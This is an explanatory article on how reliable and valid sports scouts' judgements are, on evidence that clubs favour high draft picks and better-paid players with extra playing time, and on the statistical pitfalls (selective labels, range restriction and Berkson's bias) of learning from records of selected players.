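A rating's validity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, because even an error-free rating cannot have a validity above 1. For a single rating of potential, this ceiling is √0.37, or about 0.61. (The reliability of the current ratings is also 0.61, by coincidence, and their ceiling is 0.78.) Because the reliability estimate of 0.37 is so rough, the ceiling for potential could be as low as 0.22 or as high as 0.79.

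Real scouts will fall well short of the ceiling. They would reach it only if the qualities they agree about completely determined the boy's career, and injuries, coaching and luck had no effect.

The ceiling applies to the typical scout. A scout who noticed something real that his colleagues missed could exceed it, even though his insight would count as disagreement in the reliability formula. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that no scout has an eye for talent, but a club would need a scout's track record to show that he has one.

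A club can raise the ceiling by averaging several scouts, because their separate errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* scouts, where *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For three scouts rating potential, this is (3 × 0.37) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.37) = 1.11 ÷ 1.74, or about 0.64. The table shows how the gain shrinks with each extra scout.

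| Independent scouts | Reliability of their average rating of potential | Ceiling on validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The formula assumes that the scouts' errors are independent. If one of three scouts sitting together remarks at half-time that the number 7 looks special, all three may rate him higher, and averaging will not remove an error they share. If the conversation makes their errors correlate at 0.5, the share of variation in their average rating that reflects real differences between the boys falls from 0.64 to about 0.47. Meanwhile the correlation between any two scouts' ratings rises from 0.37 to about 0.69, so they appear to agree much more. A club that measured agreement only after its scouts had talked would wrongly think their judgements had improved.

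Having scouts write down their marks before they confer prevents this, but it doesn't correct biases they already have. The PSV scouts who had no age information tended to rank older boys higher. Averaging their rankings would have evened out the random differences between scouts but kept that preference.

### Rating sheets and formulas

Rating attributes separately and combining the ratings with a fixed formula should make scouts more consistent, as this has in job interviews and other kinds of selection. Many scouts use only part of this method. *How soccer scouts identify talented players*, a survey of 125 Dutch scouts, found that 73 per cent always or very frequently knew in advance which attributes they would judge, and 69 per cent judged them separately. But 68 per cent based the final prediction on their overall impression, and only 41 per cent added up their separate ratings. The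 Swiss scouts gave similar answers, with 92 per cent often or always relying on an overall impression.

The Dutch scouts also differed over what to look for. When asked which attributes predict success, they named 59 different ones, even after the researchers grouped similar answers. The most common was technique, often described as broadly as "technical skills". Barraclough and colleagues point out that 30 staff at British academies put psychological attributes first. Half of the Dutch scouts watched children under 12, yet on average these scouts thought that nobody could reliably predict a professional career before the age of 13.6.

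Bergkamp, Meijer and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the reliability and predictive validity of performance assessments by soccer coaches*, tested whether more structure would improve ratings. They had 96 coaches and scouts rate adult professionals' performance, some with an unstructured overall judgement and some with more structured methods. Reliability was poor and predictive validity was small to moderate whichever method the raters used. Raters did not agree significantly more when a formula combined their separate ratings than when they combined the ratings in their heads.

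The raters worked for different organisations, and Bergkamp and colleagues suggested that they might have interpreted the entries on the sheet differently. The match at the Dutch academy made it possible to check this, because all 16 scouts came from one club and had trained together. The researchers replaced each scout's overall mark with the simple average of his seven entries. Reliability stayed at 0.61 for current performance and rose from 0.37 to 0.42 for potential, an increase far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

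The formula made little difference because a scout who marked a boy high on one entry usually marked him high on the others. The average correlation between entries was 0.70 for current performance and 0.77 for potential. When entries are this similar, almost any way of combining them gives nearly the same result. If *k* entries all correlate with one another at *c*, then a single entry correlates with the average of them all at:

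√((1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*) ÷ *k*)

When seven entries correlate with each other at 0.70, each one correlates with their average at 0.86. A scout who gave his mark for technique as the overall mark would therefore have nearly matched the average. If the entries were unrelated, the figure would be 0.38, and the choice of weights would matter a great deal. The scouts' actual overall marks correlated with the averages at 0.87 for current performance and 0.85 for potential.

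One possible reason for the similar marks is that good young footballers are good at most things. Another is the halo effect, in which a general impression of the player influences every rating. Daryl Morey, who took charge of the Houston Rockets' draft picks in 2007, thought he saw this among his own staff. According to *Basketball's Nerd King* (Lewis, 2016), Morey noticed that scouts formed an almost instant opinion of a player and then arranged the evidence around it. For example, they would call a prospect multipositional if they liked him and say he had no position if they didn't.

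Coaches' ratings of German youth players also fit the halo explanation, though they don't settle the matter. In *Nationwide Subjective and Objective Assessments of Potential Talent Predictors*, coaches rated players on four qualities, and the players took five tests of speed and skill. Individually, the ratings predicted later success slightly better than the tests did, but the five tests together explained more than the four ratings together, apparently because the ratings overlapped.

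A formula removes only the inconsistency that arises when a person combines ratings. It cannot help when two scouts judge the same tackle differently, which seems to be the larger problem at a football match. *Disagreement between talent scouts* recommends that scouts rate one quality for every player before moving on to the next, so that an impression of one player is less likely to affect all his ratings. Scouts could also practise rating the same players and get feedback on how far their ratings differ from a common standard. Such training has made ratings more reliable and accurate in other workplaces, and scouts seem to need it most when rating potential.

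### Scouts compared with laypeople

If experience gives scouts an eye for talent, they should predict players' careers better than people without that experience. Testing this requires a measure of how good individual players are, but football has no agreed one, so researchers often use the level at which someone plays. *Methodological Issues in Soccer Talent Identification Research* argues that because coaches and scouts decide who plays at which level, such studies partly predict selection rather than performance.

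The longest follow-up is in handball, though it has the same weakness. In *Long-Term Prognostic Validity of Talent Selections*, Schorer, Rienhoff and colleagues (2017) followed up girls who had attended a German talent camp in 2001, when they were 12 to 14. At the camp, two national coaches jointly picked the best players for an all-star game, and the regional coaches did the same in five separate groups. Years later, 12 experienced handball players and 12 people who had never played watched video from the camp and named the girls they thought most talented. Ten years after the camp, 14 of the 58 girls with complete records were playing in Germany's top two leagues.

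The national coaches classified 79.3 per cent of the girls correctly. That looks poor on this measure, because predicting that no girl would succeed would have been correct for 75.9 per cent of them. The coaches' record looks better in the counts behind the published percentages, which show how many of the girls each group picked went on to succeed.

| Who chose | Girls named | Became professionals | Professionals missed | Classified correctly |
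|---|---|---|---|---|
| National coaches | 12 | 7 | 7 | 79.3% |
| Regional coaches | 14 | 7 | 7 | 75.8% |
| Experienced players | 12 | 6 | 8 | 75.8% |
| Novices | 12 | 5 | 9 | 72.4% |
| Nobody named | 0 | 0 | 14 | 75.9% |

Picking 12 girls at random would have found about three future professionals. The national coaches found seven, so they could recognise talent to some extent. The novices found five, and a difference of two girls is far too small to show whether expertise helped.

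The comparison was also uneven, and several of its flaws favoured the coaches. They had watched the girls in person over several days, had seen their results in fitness and skill tests, and already knew some of them. The novices saw only five minutes of attacking play per match, on video. The national coaches also later trained the girls they selected, which may have improved those girls' careers. The novices had an advantage too, because their list pooled the votes of 12 people and the number of votes a girl needed was chosen afterwards to give the best fit. The regional coaches' and players' lists had a similar advantage.

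The researchers also built a formula from the girls' test results, and it classified 85.2 per cent of them correctly. But they chose its tests and weights after they knew which girls had succeeded, and never tried it on a new group, so the figure doesn't show how well the formula would predict success.

Two girls from the camp later played for Germany. One, a goalkeeper, was on every coach's list. The national coaches had not picked the other, and only two of the regional groups had named her. She said she started training hard after the first selection camps, so no observer at the camp could have seen that change.

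Stroemer (2024), in *Can Soccer Scouts Identify Talent Better Than Laypeople?*, made the conditions more equal by giving scouts and laypeople the same information on paper. The study is a master's thesis from the University of Groningen, which cautions that approving a thesis does not guarantee the quality of its research. The judges were 18 scouts from the professional club FC Groningen and 50 laypeople, who were amateur players, fans and others with some interest in football. Each judge read profiles of 50 real central defenders, with scores for tackling, interceptions, sprint speed and game insight, and rated how valuable each player was. The ratings correlated with market values at 0.61 on average for the scouts and 0.65 for the laypeople. Averaging three laypeople's ratings raised the correlation to 0.68.

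The thesis also replaced each scout with a formula. A regression on the scout's 50 ratings showed the average weight he gave each score, and the formula applied those same weights to every player. Each of the 18 scouts did worse than the formula made from his own ratings, averaging 0.61 against the formulas' 0.67. A formula did help here, because all the scouts received identical scores and could only make errors in combining them.

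The thesis shows that scouts were no better than fans at estimating a player's market value from four skill scores. It provides little evidence about how well scouts judge players by watching them, because the scouts never saw anyone play. The skill scores came from the database of the FIFA video game, and the market values from a website that publishes the game's data. The researchers had also removed players whose value the four scores predicted badly, and those are the players about whom an expert might have known something extra.

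### What clubs' own records show

Clubs have the best evidence on scouts' accuracy, because they keep the reports and can check them against players' careers, but outsiders seldom see it. One exception is the Cincinnati Reds' database of more than 73,000 scouting reports from 1991 to 2003, which a former member of the baseball club's front office gave to The Ringer.

The analysts found that some scouts were habitually generous and others strict. If a generous scout gives all his players five extra points, his ranking of them doesn't change, but they will look better than a strict colleague's players. Scouts also avoided extreme grades, so most players ended up near the middle of the 20–80 scale. This bunching loses information because players of quite different promise get the same grade.

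The rescaling that some clubs do corrects much of the first problem. In its simplest form, it compares each grade with the scout's usual grades:

adjusted grade = (grade − the scout's average) ÷ the scout's standard deviation

If a strict scout's grades average 42 with a standard deviation of 4, and a generous scout's average 50 with a standard deviation of 8, then a 50 from the strict scout is a stronger recommendation than a 55 from the generous one. The 50 is two standard deviations above the strict scout's average, while the 55 is only about 0.6 above the generous scout's. Sig Mejdal, then assistant general manager of the Baltimore Orioles, said clubs correct for these differences in their projections and leave the scout's report unchanged. According to Keith Law, the Toronto Blue Jays had too few reports in usable electronic form to attempt this in the early 2000s.

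The correction would unfairly lower the grades of players in a strong region, where a scout's average should be high. It also cannot distinguish between two players if a cautious scout graded both 45. Some clubs now ask scouts for probabilities as well as grades. Two hitters might both get a 40, even though one has no chance of becoming an average major-league hitter and the other has a 10 per cent chance of becoming better than average.

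Even perfectly adjusted grades would have reflected scouts' mistaken ideas about which players succeed. In the years the database covers, scouts paid too much attention to batting average and too little to statistics that predicted better, and they valued catchers more for their throwing arms than for how well they received pitches. They also overvalued athletes who had yet to show that they could play. One of the Reds' scouts wrote in 1997 that Brandon Larson would "develop into a fine hitter". The club took him with the 14th pick, but he never became one. Mejdal still thought that scouts' reports added a great deal of predictive power to models that already used all of a club's statistics.

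Clubs most want to know which of their scouts to believe. The Ringer interviewed Hank Sargent, the Reds scout with the most accurate record in the database. But in any large group of scouts, luck alone would give someone the best record, so a club needs to know whether that scout will remain the most accurate.

At the Rockets, Morey tested his staff's past predictions. He had hired most of his scouts himself and thought highly of them. Lewis reports that Morey found no evidence that any of them was better than the others, or better than the market, at predicting who would succeed in the National Basketball Association (NBA). Matching the market is still an achievement, because the draft order combines the opinions of every club. But a scout who does no better than the market gives his club no advantage over the others.

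Lewis gives no figures for the test, and one would expect a null result from small samples even if some scouts were better. Suppose one scout's ratings have a predictive validity of 0.40, another's have 0.30, and they rate different players. Each would need about 600 rated players with known careers before a gap of that size typically stood out from chance. Together they would need 1,200 players, which is twenty NBA drafts at about 60 players a year.

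## Does being picked early help a player succeed?

When Morey checked his scouts' predictions against players' careers, he used the careers to measure how good the players were. But a career also depends on what clubs do after they choose. The result can be self-fulfilling selection, in which a player taken early gets more opportunity or training than an equally good player taken late, and his better results then seem to confirm the club's judgment.

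Being picked early can help a player most obviously through playing time. A player who is on the court more scores more points and gets more practice against the best opponents. Coaching may matter too. National Hockey League clubs often give their prospects individual sessions, strength programmes and mentors, according to Farah's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Talent Identification and Development*. A club short of coaches might spend more of their time on its first-round picks. It might also be more patient with them, benching an unknown player after three bad games but a high pick only after thirty.

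Expectations can affect a player without anyone intending it, which psychologists call the Pygmalion effect. A coach who believes that a boy will become a professional may set him harder exercises, correct him more often and put his mistakes down to youth. The boy may train harder because he now thinks of himself as a future professional. Being selected may also build his self-confidence, which the Belgian study linked to players' later careers. High expectations can also hurt. *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (Leeds, Leeds and Motomura, 2013) mentions that fans turned against Adam Morrison, the third player chosen in his basketball draft, when he did not live up to his promise.

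The evidence is mostly about playing time, because leagues publish minutes played but nobody publishes how much coaching a player gets or how confident he feels.

### Stubbornness or better information

A sunk cost is money or effort that someone has already spent and cannot get back. A first-round pick is a sunk cost once a club has used it, so the coach should play whoever helps the team most. According to the sunk-cost explanation, clubs instead keep playing a disappointing high pick because benching him would mean admitting they wasted the pick.

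The rational explanation is that the club knows more about a high pick than his statistics show. It has watched him for years, read his medical reports and seen him train every day. If clubs draft partly on such private information, a player's pick number is evidence of his quality. Of two players with the same statistics this season, the one taken fifth is then probably a better prospect than the one taken 35th, so a coach has good reason to play him more.

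Leeds and colleagues list other sensible motives. A club may play a struggling high pick so that other clubs think he is still developing and will still trade for him. High picks also cost more, which leaves less money for replacements. In the 2013–14 season, the first pick in the basketball draft earned about $4.4 million to $5.2 million and the last pick of the first round about $0.9 million to $1.1 million, while second-round players had no guaranteed contract.

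Under either explanation, a high pick gets extra minutes, which improve his record. The explanations differ in how much of that record he would have earned anyway. High picks should go on to do better than later picks with the same statistics if clubs know something the statistics don't show, but not if sunk costs are the reason for the extra minutes.

### Three studies of basketball

*Sunk Costs in the NBA* (Staw and Hoang, 1995) was one of the first tests of the effect of sunk costs outside the laboratory. Staw and Hoang tested whether pick number predicted playing time among players chosen in the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 NBA drafts. They allowed for injuries, trades, playing position and performance, measured by scores for scoring, toughness and quickness. In their second season, players got about 23 fewer minutes for each place further down the draft. By the fifth season,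 the difference was about 14 minutes per place. The gap between the first player chosen and the 29th was 638 minutes in the second season and 386 in the fifth, and few players exceed 3,000 minutes in a season. Farah reports that, in the same study, each later place raised a player's risk of dropping out of the league by 3 per cent and his chance of being traded by 3 per cent.

Staw and Hoang rejected the idea that clubs had rational grounds for favouring high picks. Pick number predicted performance poorly in the fourth and fifth seasons, so clubs had little reason by then to expect more of their high picks. Staw and Hoang also found that players who got more minutes performed better the following season, but that high picks gained no more from the extra minutes than low picks did. A club that wanted to develop its players would therefore have had no reason to favour the high ones. The same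 finding suggests how a high pick can come to look justified, because high picks got more minutes and players with more minutes improved. Some of that improvement may have come before the extra minutes, though, since coaches tend to give more time to players who are already getting better.

In *The econometrics and behavioral economics of escalation of commitment*, Camerer and Weber (1999) thought that rational explanations had to be properly tested before anyone could blame sunk costs. They studied players drafted from 1986 to 1991 and added the price of each player's trading cards as a measure of his popularity. In one analysis they replaced players' actual statistics with forecasts based on past statistics and pick number. If clubs use pick number only to predict a player's quality, it should have no further effect once the forecast is included. In the third season it still had one, with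 each earlier place in the draft bringing almost 30 more minutes of playing time. In the fourth and fifth seasons the effect was not distinguishable from zero. Camerer and Weber concluded that clubs do favour high picks beyond their merits, but by less and for a shorter time than Staw and Hoang had found.

Leeds and colleagues used a different method, regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. From 1995, the last player picked in the first round received a three-year guaranteed contract, while the first player picked in the second round had to negotiate one that often guaranteed nothing. These two players should be about equally good, so if the first-round player plays far more, the likely cause is the contract or the prestige of being a first-round pick.

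They also tested the cut-off at the end of the "lottery", the early picks that go to clubs that missed the playoffs. The last lottery pick earns only about 5 per cent more than the next player but gets more publicity, so a jump there would point to pride more than money.

Leeds and colleagues followed 409 players from the drafts of 1995 to 2005 over their first five seasons. They measured playing time as a share of the minutes each player was available, excluding games missed through injury or suspension. Among those who played at all, lottery picks were on court for 53 per cent of that time, other first-round picks for 36 per cent and second-round picks for 26 per cent. After allowing for performance, they found no sign that being picked just inside the lottery or the first round earned a player more minutes. The few statistically significant estimates were negative. They concluded that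 clubs care about performance and ignore what they have already spent.

### What a cut-off can and cannot detect

A cut-off design can detect a sudden jump but not an advantage that shrinks gradually with each pick. If each later place in the draft means 23 fewer minutes a season, the drop between rounds is the same as the drop between any other two neighbouring picks. The design then correctly finds no jump, even though the first player chosen gets over 600 minutes more than the 29th. Staw and Hoang's slope and Leeds and colleagues' finding of no jump can therefore both be right.

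Camerer and Weber had also looked for an extra advantage from being picked in the first round, on top of the slope. They found none in the second and fifth seasons, and the estimate was negative in the third and fourth. The two studies' results on the jump therefore agree.

Leeds and colleagues found mixed evidence that pick number itself matters, with a significant effect in about half of their analyses. Among players taken soon after the lottery, each later pick was associated with 1.2 percentage points less playing time in the third season, or about 49 minutes over a full schedule. That estimate could be due to chance, but it is at least as large as Staw and Hoang's.

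The design also needs many players close to the line, and basketball drafts are short. In the first season, Leeds and colleagues' best estimate was that being in the first round added 7 percentage points of playing time. Their published figures imply a plausible range from 5 points fewer to 19 points more, or from about 190 minutes fewer to 750 more over a full season, so the study could have missed a large effect. In the third season, their best estimate was that being in the first round reduced playing time by 11 points.

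Missing players may explain why the estimates turned negative. Eleven drafts with ten picks on each side of the line between rounds give about 220 players, but the analysis of third seasons included only 98. About half of all second-round players never played, whereas the first-round players did. The second-round players who remained were probably the best of their group, perhaps in ways that don't show up in statistics, which would make it look as if clubs favoured them. Leeds and colleagues reply that they wanted to know how clubs treat players who make the team, and that performance did not jump at the line. But a guaranteed contract may help a player mainly by keeping him on the team, and a study limited to players who reached 500 minutes in at least one season cannot detect that effect.

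Less obviously, the players on either side of the line usually go to very different clubs. The last pick of the first round normally belongs to a club with one of the best records, and the next pick to a club with one of the worst, where a newcomer has less competition for playing time. Leeds and colleagues allowed for each club's record in the previous season, which should correct for much of this difference.

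Clubs may also have changed their behaviour. The 1995 agreement between the league and its players cut rookie salaries by 30 to 50 per cent and fixed them by pick number. Farah suggests that general managers felt less committed to contracts they had not negotiated, and cites older research in which people stuck by an employee only if they had promoted him themselves.

### Football, hockey and players' pay

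American football has a cut-off like basketball's, and there the jump does appear. Keefer (2017), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League*, compared players chosen near the line between the first two rounds. The first-round players were no more productive but earned more. He estimated that each 10 per cent increase in pay, measured as a share of the club's salary limit, led to 2.7 more games as a starter. Farah puts the pay gap at the line at about 30 per cent, which would imply about eight extra starts in a 16-game season. That is a very large effect to credit to pay alone, and the label "first-round pick" may also influence coaches. The order of picks should work against this result, since late first-round players tend to join good teams with few vacancies.

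In 2011 American football fixed its rookie salaries, much as basketball had done in 1995. If Farah's explanation for basketball were complete, the jump should have shrunk. Keefer (2021), in *Did the 2011 Change to NFL Rookie Compensation Alter How Sunk Costs Affect Utilization?*, found a jump of similar size, with second-round players starting fewer games and playing fewer snaps than first-round players. But the difference lasted only for the rookie season. He also found that changes of coach and a coach's success mattered.

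Pay seems to influence playing time well beyond the draft. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, another of Keefer's studies looked at football defenders and controlled for performance. In that study, a 15 per cent rise in pay affected a linebacker's playing time as much as five to 11 more solo tackles did, and the effect lasted throughout an average career.

Such comparisons are difficult because clubs pay more for players they think are better. In basketball, new television contracts raised the league's salary limit, and players whose old contracts had run out signed new ones worth 82 per cent more on average. Keefer, in *Sunk costs in the NBA* (2021), used this jump to estimate the effect of pay and found that the increase brought these players 1.93 more minutes a game, about as much as a one-standard-deviation rise in productivity. Clubs' private information about a player cannot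 easily explain those minutes, because the extra money came from television. But clubs might still have planned larger roles for the players they signed that summer.

A more ordinary comparison gives a smaller effect. The economists Alexander Hinton and Yiguo Sun analysed 465 NBA players over four seasons, allowing for both the players' own performances and their teammates'. According to the University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019), players got 42 to 48 seconds more court time a game than equally good players paid less than half as much.

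Ice hockey can help show whether clubs favour high picks when money is not involved, because the league gives nearly all new players the same standard contract. Farah and Baker (2021), in *Eliminating buyer's remorse*, studied 219 forwards from the first two rounds of the 2007 to 2014 drafts. After adjusting for injuries, penalties, moves between clubs and six measures of play, they found that second-round players got 44 seconds less playing time a game than first-round players, with a plausible range of 23 to 65 seconds. The average forward in the sample played about 11 minutes at even strength. If sunk costs explain this gap, clubs are responding to the draft pick they used rather than the salary. But the study compared whole rounds rather than players picked just before and after a cut-off. The first round contains better prospects, so coaches may have been responding to qualities that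 the six measures missed.

In Australian football, Borland, Lee and Macdonald (2011) found only minimal effects of this kind.

The table converts the basketball and hockey results into minutes over a full 82-game season. The results come from different comparisons, so only their rough sizes are worth comparing.

| Study | Who is compared | Extra minutes a season |
|---|---|---|
| Staw and Hoang | First player chosen v 29th, second season | 638 |
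| Camerer and Weber | First player of round one v first of round two, seasons two and three | 320–475 |
| Leeds and colleagues | Just inside v just outside the first round | No reliable difference |
| Keefer, basketball | Free agents after an 82 per cent rise in pay | About 160 |
| University of Guelph | Higher-paid v equally good player on less than half the salary | About 60 |
| Farah and Baker | First-round v second-round hockey forwards | About 60 |

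High picks and expensive players seem to get somewhat more playing time than their statistics justify, at least early in their careers. In basketball, the advantage of being drafted early was large in the 1980s but is less certain after 1995. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from teams' stubbornness. Keefer's study of the television windfall is the best evidence that some of it does, but it covers established players, not new ones.

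All of these studies control for a player's performance. That is the right way to detect favouritism, but it misses part of self-fulfilling selection. If early playing time makes a player better, he earns his later playing time by playing well, and the studies count it as merit.

### Youth academies

The players in these studies were adults already in a professional league. Causal studies of selection into youth academies and squads are scarce, although a club has far more influence over a boy of 12 than over a man of 22. Most research compares children in a programme with children outside it, or early entrants with late ones, and these groups differed before selection.

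At the German handball camp, the national coaches later trained the girls they had picked, so those girls' success may reflect good judgement, good training or both. Nobody can know how they would have done without the extra coaching.

A cut-off design could help here as well. If an academy ranked 40 boys at a trial and took the top 18, researchers could compare those ranked 16th to 18th with those ranked 19th to 21st. Six boys would be too few, so they would need rankings from many trials. Clubs would have to write down the full order before deciding, then track the boys they turned away, including those who stopped playing. Coaches would also have to avoid moving a favourite up from 19th to 18th, because the boys on each side of the line would no longer be alike.

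Early selection is not always self-fulfilling, since the children who enter talent programmes earliest tend not to become the best adult players. Any advantage from starting early was too small to make up for choosing the wrong children.

### How favouritism gets into a model

Total wins over a career are a natural outcome measure for a draft model, but totals depend on minutes. Take two players who each add 0.002 wins for every minute they play. One gets 1,500 minutes in a season and the other 500:

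1,500 × 0.002 = 3 wins

500 × 0.002 = 1 win

A player can be credited with three wins and an equally good player with only one because the first played more minutes. If clubs gave him those minutes because they liked his height, a model trained on total wins will attribute the two extra wins to height. It will rank tall players higher in the next draft, and if the club takes them early and plays them more, the new results will seem to support the model. The same records would also make the scout who recommended the taller player, or an executive who overrode a ranking to take him, look better than they deserve.

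Dividing wins by minutes puts these two players level again. But the rate is unreliable for someone who has played only a few minutes, and a player who never reaches the league has no rate at all. Leaving such players out would ignore roughly half of those drafted, who never establish a meaningful career. The rate also doesn't remove the effect of favouritism if playing time improves players. If the favoured player's extra minutes raise him to 0.0025 wins a minute by his third season, his rate will be higher because he has become a better player.

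PRISM, a basketball draft model, judges careers by totals, with adjustments meant to reduce the problems totals cause. It compares two prospects at a time and predicts which will have the better NBA career, based on the draft classes of 2010 to 2021. Silver Bulletin's *How our PRISM NBA draft model works* defines the better career as the one with more total wins above replacement over a player's first seven seasons, counting any negative season as zero. A player who never reaches the league scores zero, so he can stay in the data.

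The later seasons count for more in the sum because, according to Silver Bulletin, players earn their later minutes, whereas they get many of their early ones because of draft hype.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this can change a comparison. An early pick adds 0.002 wins a minute and a late pick adds 0.0025, so the late pick is the better player. For three seasons, the early pick plays 1,500 minutes a season and the late pick plays 500. After that, the coaches treat them alike, and each plays 1,000 minutes a season for the next four seasons.

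| | Seasons 1–3 | Seasons 4–7 | Simple total | Total with seasons 1–3 at a quarter weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pick | 9 wins | 8 wins | 17 | 10.25 |
| Late pick | 3.75 wins | 10 wins | 13.75 | 10.94 |

With a simple total, the model learns that the early pick had the better career, but with the weights it correctly learns that the later pick did. The weights don't fully solve the problem, because the early pick would still come out ahead if the two players were equally good.

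PRISM gives less weight to training pairs in which only one player established himself, and leaves out pairs in which neither did. Its designers consider it fairly easy to tell future NBA players from the rest, and they want the model to work on harder comparisons. As a side effect, the model learns less from who got a chance. Counting negative seasons as zero has the opposite effect, because an extra season on court can raise a player's total but never lower it, though it also protects a young player who is still learning.

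Weighting later seasons works only if favouritism towards early picks fades. Camerer and Weber's results suggest that it does by the fourth season. In Keefer's study of football after 2011, the jump at the line between rounds was gone after one season. But Staw and Hoang still found favouritism in the fifth season, and the University of Guelph's results suggest that a large second contract can itself bring extra minutes. The weights also cannot help a late pick whose club released him after two seasons, because he has no later seasons to count. According to Farah, Staw and Hoang's first-round players lasted 3.3 years longer in the league than their second-round players.

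## What can records of selected players not tell a club?

A player released after two seasons has only a short record at the club, and a player it never signs has none. The club knows how the players it chose turned out, but it almost never finds out how the rejected ones would have done with the same coaching and chances to play.

Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known result a model learns from, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determined who has one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will turn up for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

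A model that learns from such records estimates something other than what the club wants to know. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, the aim is to estimate

P(success | recorded facts)

but the model estimates

P(success | recorded facts, and a person chose him)

Suppose an academy's scouts have accepted slow boys only if they were exceptional passers, and many of those boys did well. If the records contain sprint times but nothing about passing, a model trained on them will predict that slow boys do about as well as quick ones. It will then rank slow boys with ordinary passing too high.

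The missing results also make a model hard to compare with the people it might replace. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working on a model for small loans. If the model would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the repayment record showed which decision was right, but if it would have granted a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

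An academy's records also cannot show how many future professionals a model would have selected. Suppose an academy took 20 of 100 boys at a trial, and four became professionals. A model would have taken 12 of those 20, including three of the four, plus eight boys the academy turned away. The model's list would contain three professionals if none of those eight could have made it, and 11 if all of them could have. Eight out of eight is not believable, but the academy's records cannot narrow the range. Drafts are easier to study because another club often takes the player whom the first one passed over.

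### Range restriction

Selection also distorts what a club learns about the players it did take. They are more alike than the candidates were, and a quality that hardly varies between players cannot explain much of the difference in their results. Statisticians call this range restriction. Nylon Calculus' *More on the NBA Draft and why the tallest men can’t dribble* (2017) gives the example of height, which seems to matter less for rebounding among players of at least 6 feet 10 inches than in a sample that includes shorter men.

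*Methodological Issues in Soccer Talent Identification Research*, a 2019 critique by Bergkamp and four colleagues, discusses a study of boys at a national football academy. Among the under-16s, height and muscular power separated future internationals from future amateurs moderately well. Sprints over 10 to 40 metres and a jump test did not clearly separate internationals, professionals and amateurs. Bergkamp and colleagues warn against concluding that speed is unimportant in football, since the academy had probably taken only quick boys.

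If a club chose its players on a test score alone, it can estimate how well the test predicts among all the candidates:

r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation between the test and later results among the selected players, *u* is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those selected, and *r′* is the estimate for all candidates. If *r* is 0.20 and the candidates' scores are twice as spread out as the selected players' scores, then

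r′ = (0.20 × 2) ÷ √(1 + 0.04 × 3) = 0.40 ÷ 1.058 ≈ 0.38

A test that seemed to explain 4 per cent of the variation in results would explain about 14 per cent among all the candidates.

The formula assumes that results rise in a straight line with test scores and scatter equally widely around that line at every level. Speed might matter a lot up to some point and little beyond it, in which case the link between speed and results among quick boys would be a poor guide to the link among all boys. The club also has to measure the spread of scores in the right group. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021), a US Air Force laboratory report, gives the example of a law school that uses the national spread of test scores instead of the spread among its own applicants. The law school would probably correct too much, and so would an academy that used figures for all the boys in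 the country when it only sees boys recommended by local coaches. For an academy deciding which of its present 15-year-olds to keep, the uncorrected 0.20 may be the relevant figure.

Carretta and Ree also describe a check of the correction formula on 147,288 sets of US Navy enlistment test scores. The researchers varied the share of recruits selected, from 100 per cent down to 10 per cent, and the tests' predictive validity fell steadily as selection became stricter. The corrected figures were always closer to the true values than the uncorrected ones, but they were less accurate when selection was very strict, and academies can select less than 10 per cent of candidates.

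However, clubs rarely select on a single recorded score. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, point out that selection almost always depends on something other than the test, and often on judgements nobody recorded as numbers. The formula then usually corrects too little, because test scores are partly chance. Suppose sprint times among all candidates have a variance of 100, of which 80 reflects real differences in speed and 20 reflects luck on the day. Scouts who have never seen the times choose boys who look quick. The chosen boys are more alike in real speed, but luck varies as much as before. If the variance of their times is 49, luck accounts for 20 of it and real speed for 29. The *u* calculated from the times is √(100 ÷ 49), or 1.43, but the *u* for real speed is √(80 ÷ 29), or 1.66.

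Le and Schmidt tested a newer formula that allows for this. It assumes that what the selectors saw affects later success only through the quality the test measures. That will seldom be true in sport, because scouts at a match also notice passing, courage and positioning, which help a player independently of that quality. In Le and Schmidt's calculations, the newer formula was still more accurate than the old one when the assumption failed, but neither formula can recover what scouts noticed and did not write down.

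### Why height can look harmful in basketball

When clubs select players partly on unrecorded judgements, a correlation found among all candidates can disappear or reverse among those selected. SCORE Network's *Berkson’s Bias* (2026), a teaching module, compares height with offensive rating, a measure of how well a player attacks. Among American college players, taller men have modestly better ratings. Among those NBA clubs drafted, the advantage disappears and may reverse.

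In a made-up example, a club looks at 100 candidates and signs anyone who is tall or skilled. Being tall adds one win a season to any player's value, and being skilled adds three.

| Candidates | Number | Wins each | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall and skilled | 25 | 4 | Yes |
| Tall, not skilled | 25 | 1 | Yes |
| Short and skilled | 25 | 3 | Yes |
| Short, not skilled | 25 | 0 | No |

Among all 100 candidates, the tall ones average 2.5 wins and the short ones 1.5. Among the 75 the club signed, the tall players still average 2.5 but the short ones average 3, because short players had to be skilled to be signed and tall players did not. An analyst with only the club's records would conclude that height lowers a player's wins by half a win, although it adds one win for every player. A commenter on the statistics blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2020) suggested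 the same explanation for a possible negative link between height and skill in the NBA.

The correction formula makes this mistake worse. Because *u* is always positive, *r′* has the same sign as *r*, and a correlation of −0.10 with a *u* of 2 becomes about −0.20. If the club had recorded skill, it could compare tall and short players of equal skill and see that height adds one win, since the skilled tall players are worth 4 wins and the skilled short ones 3. It can't make that comparison if its scouts judged skill by eye and kept no notes.

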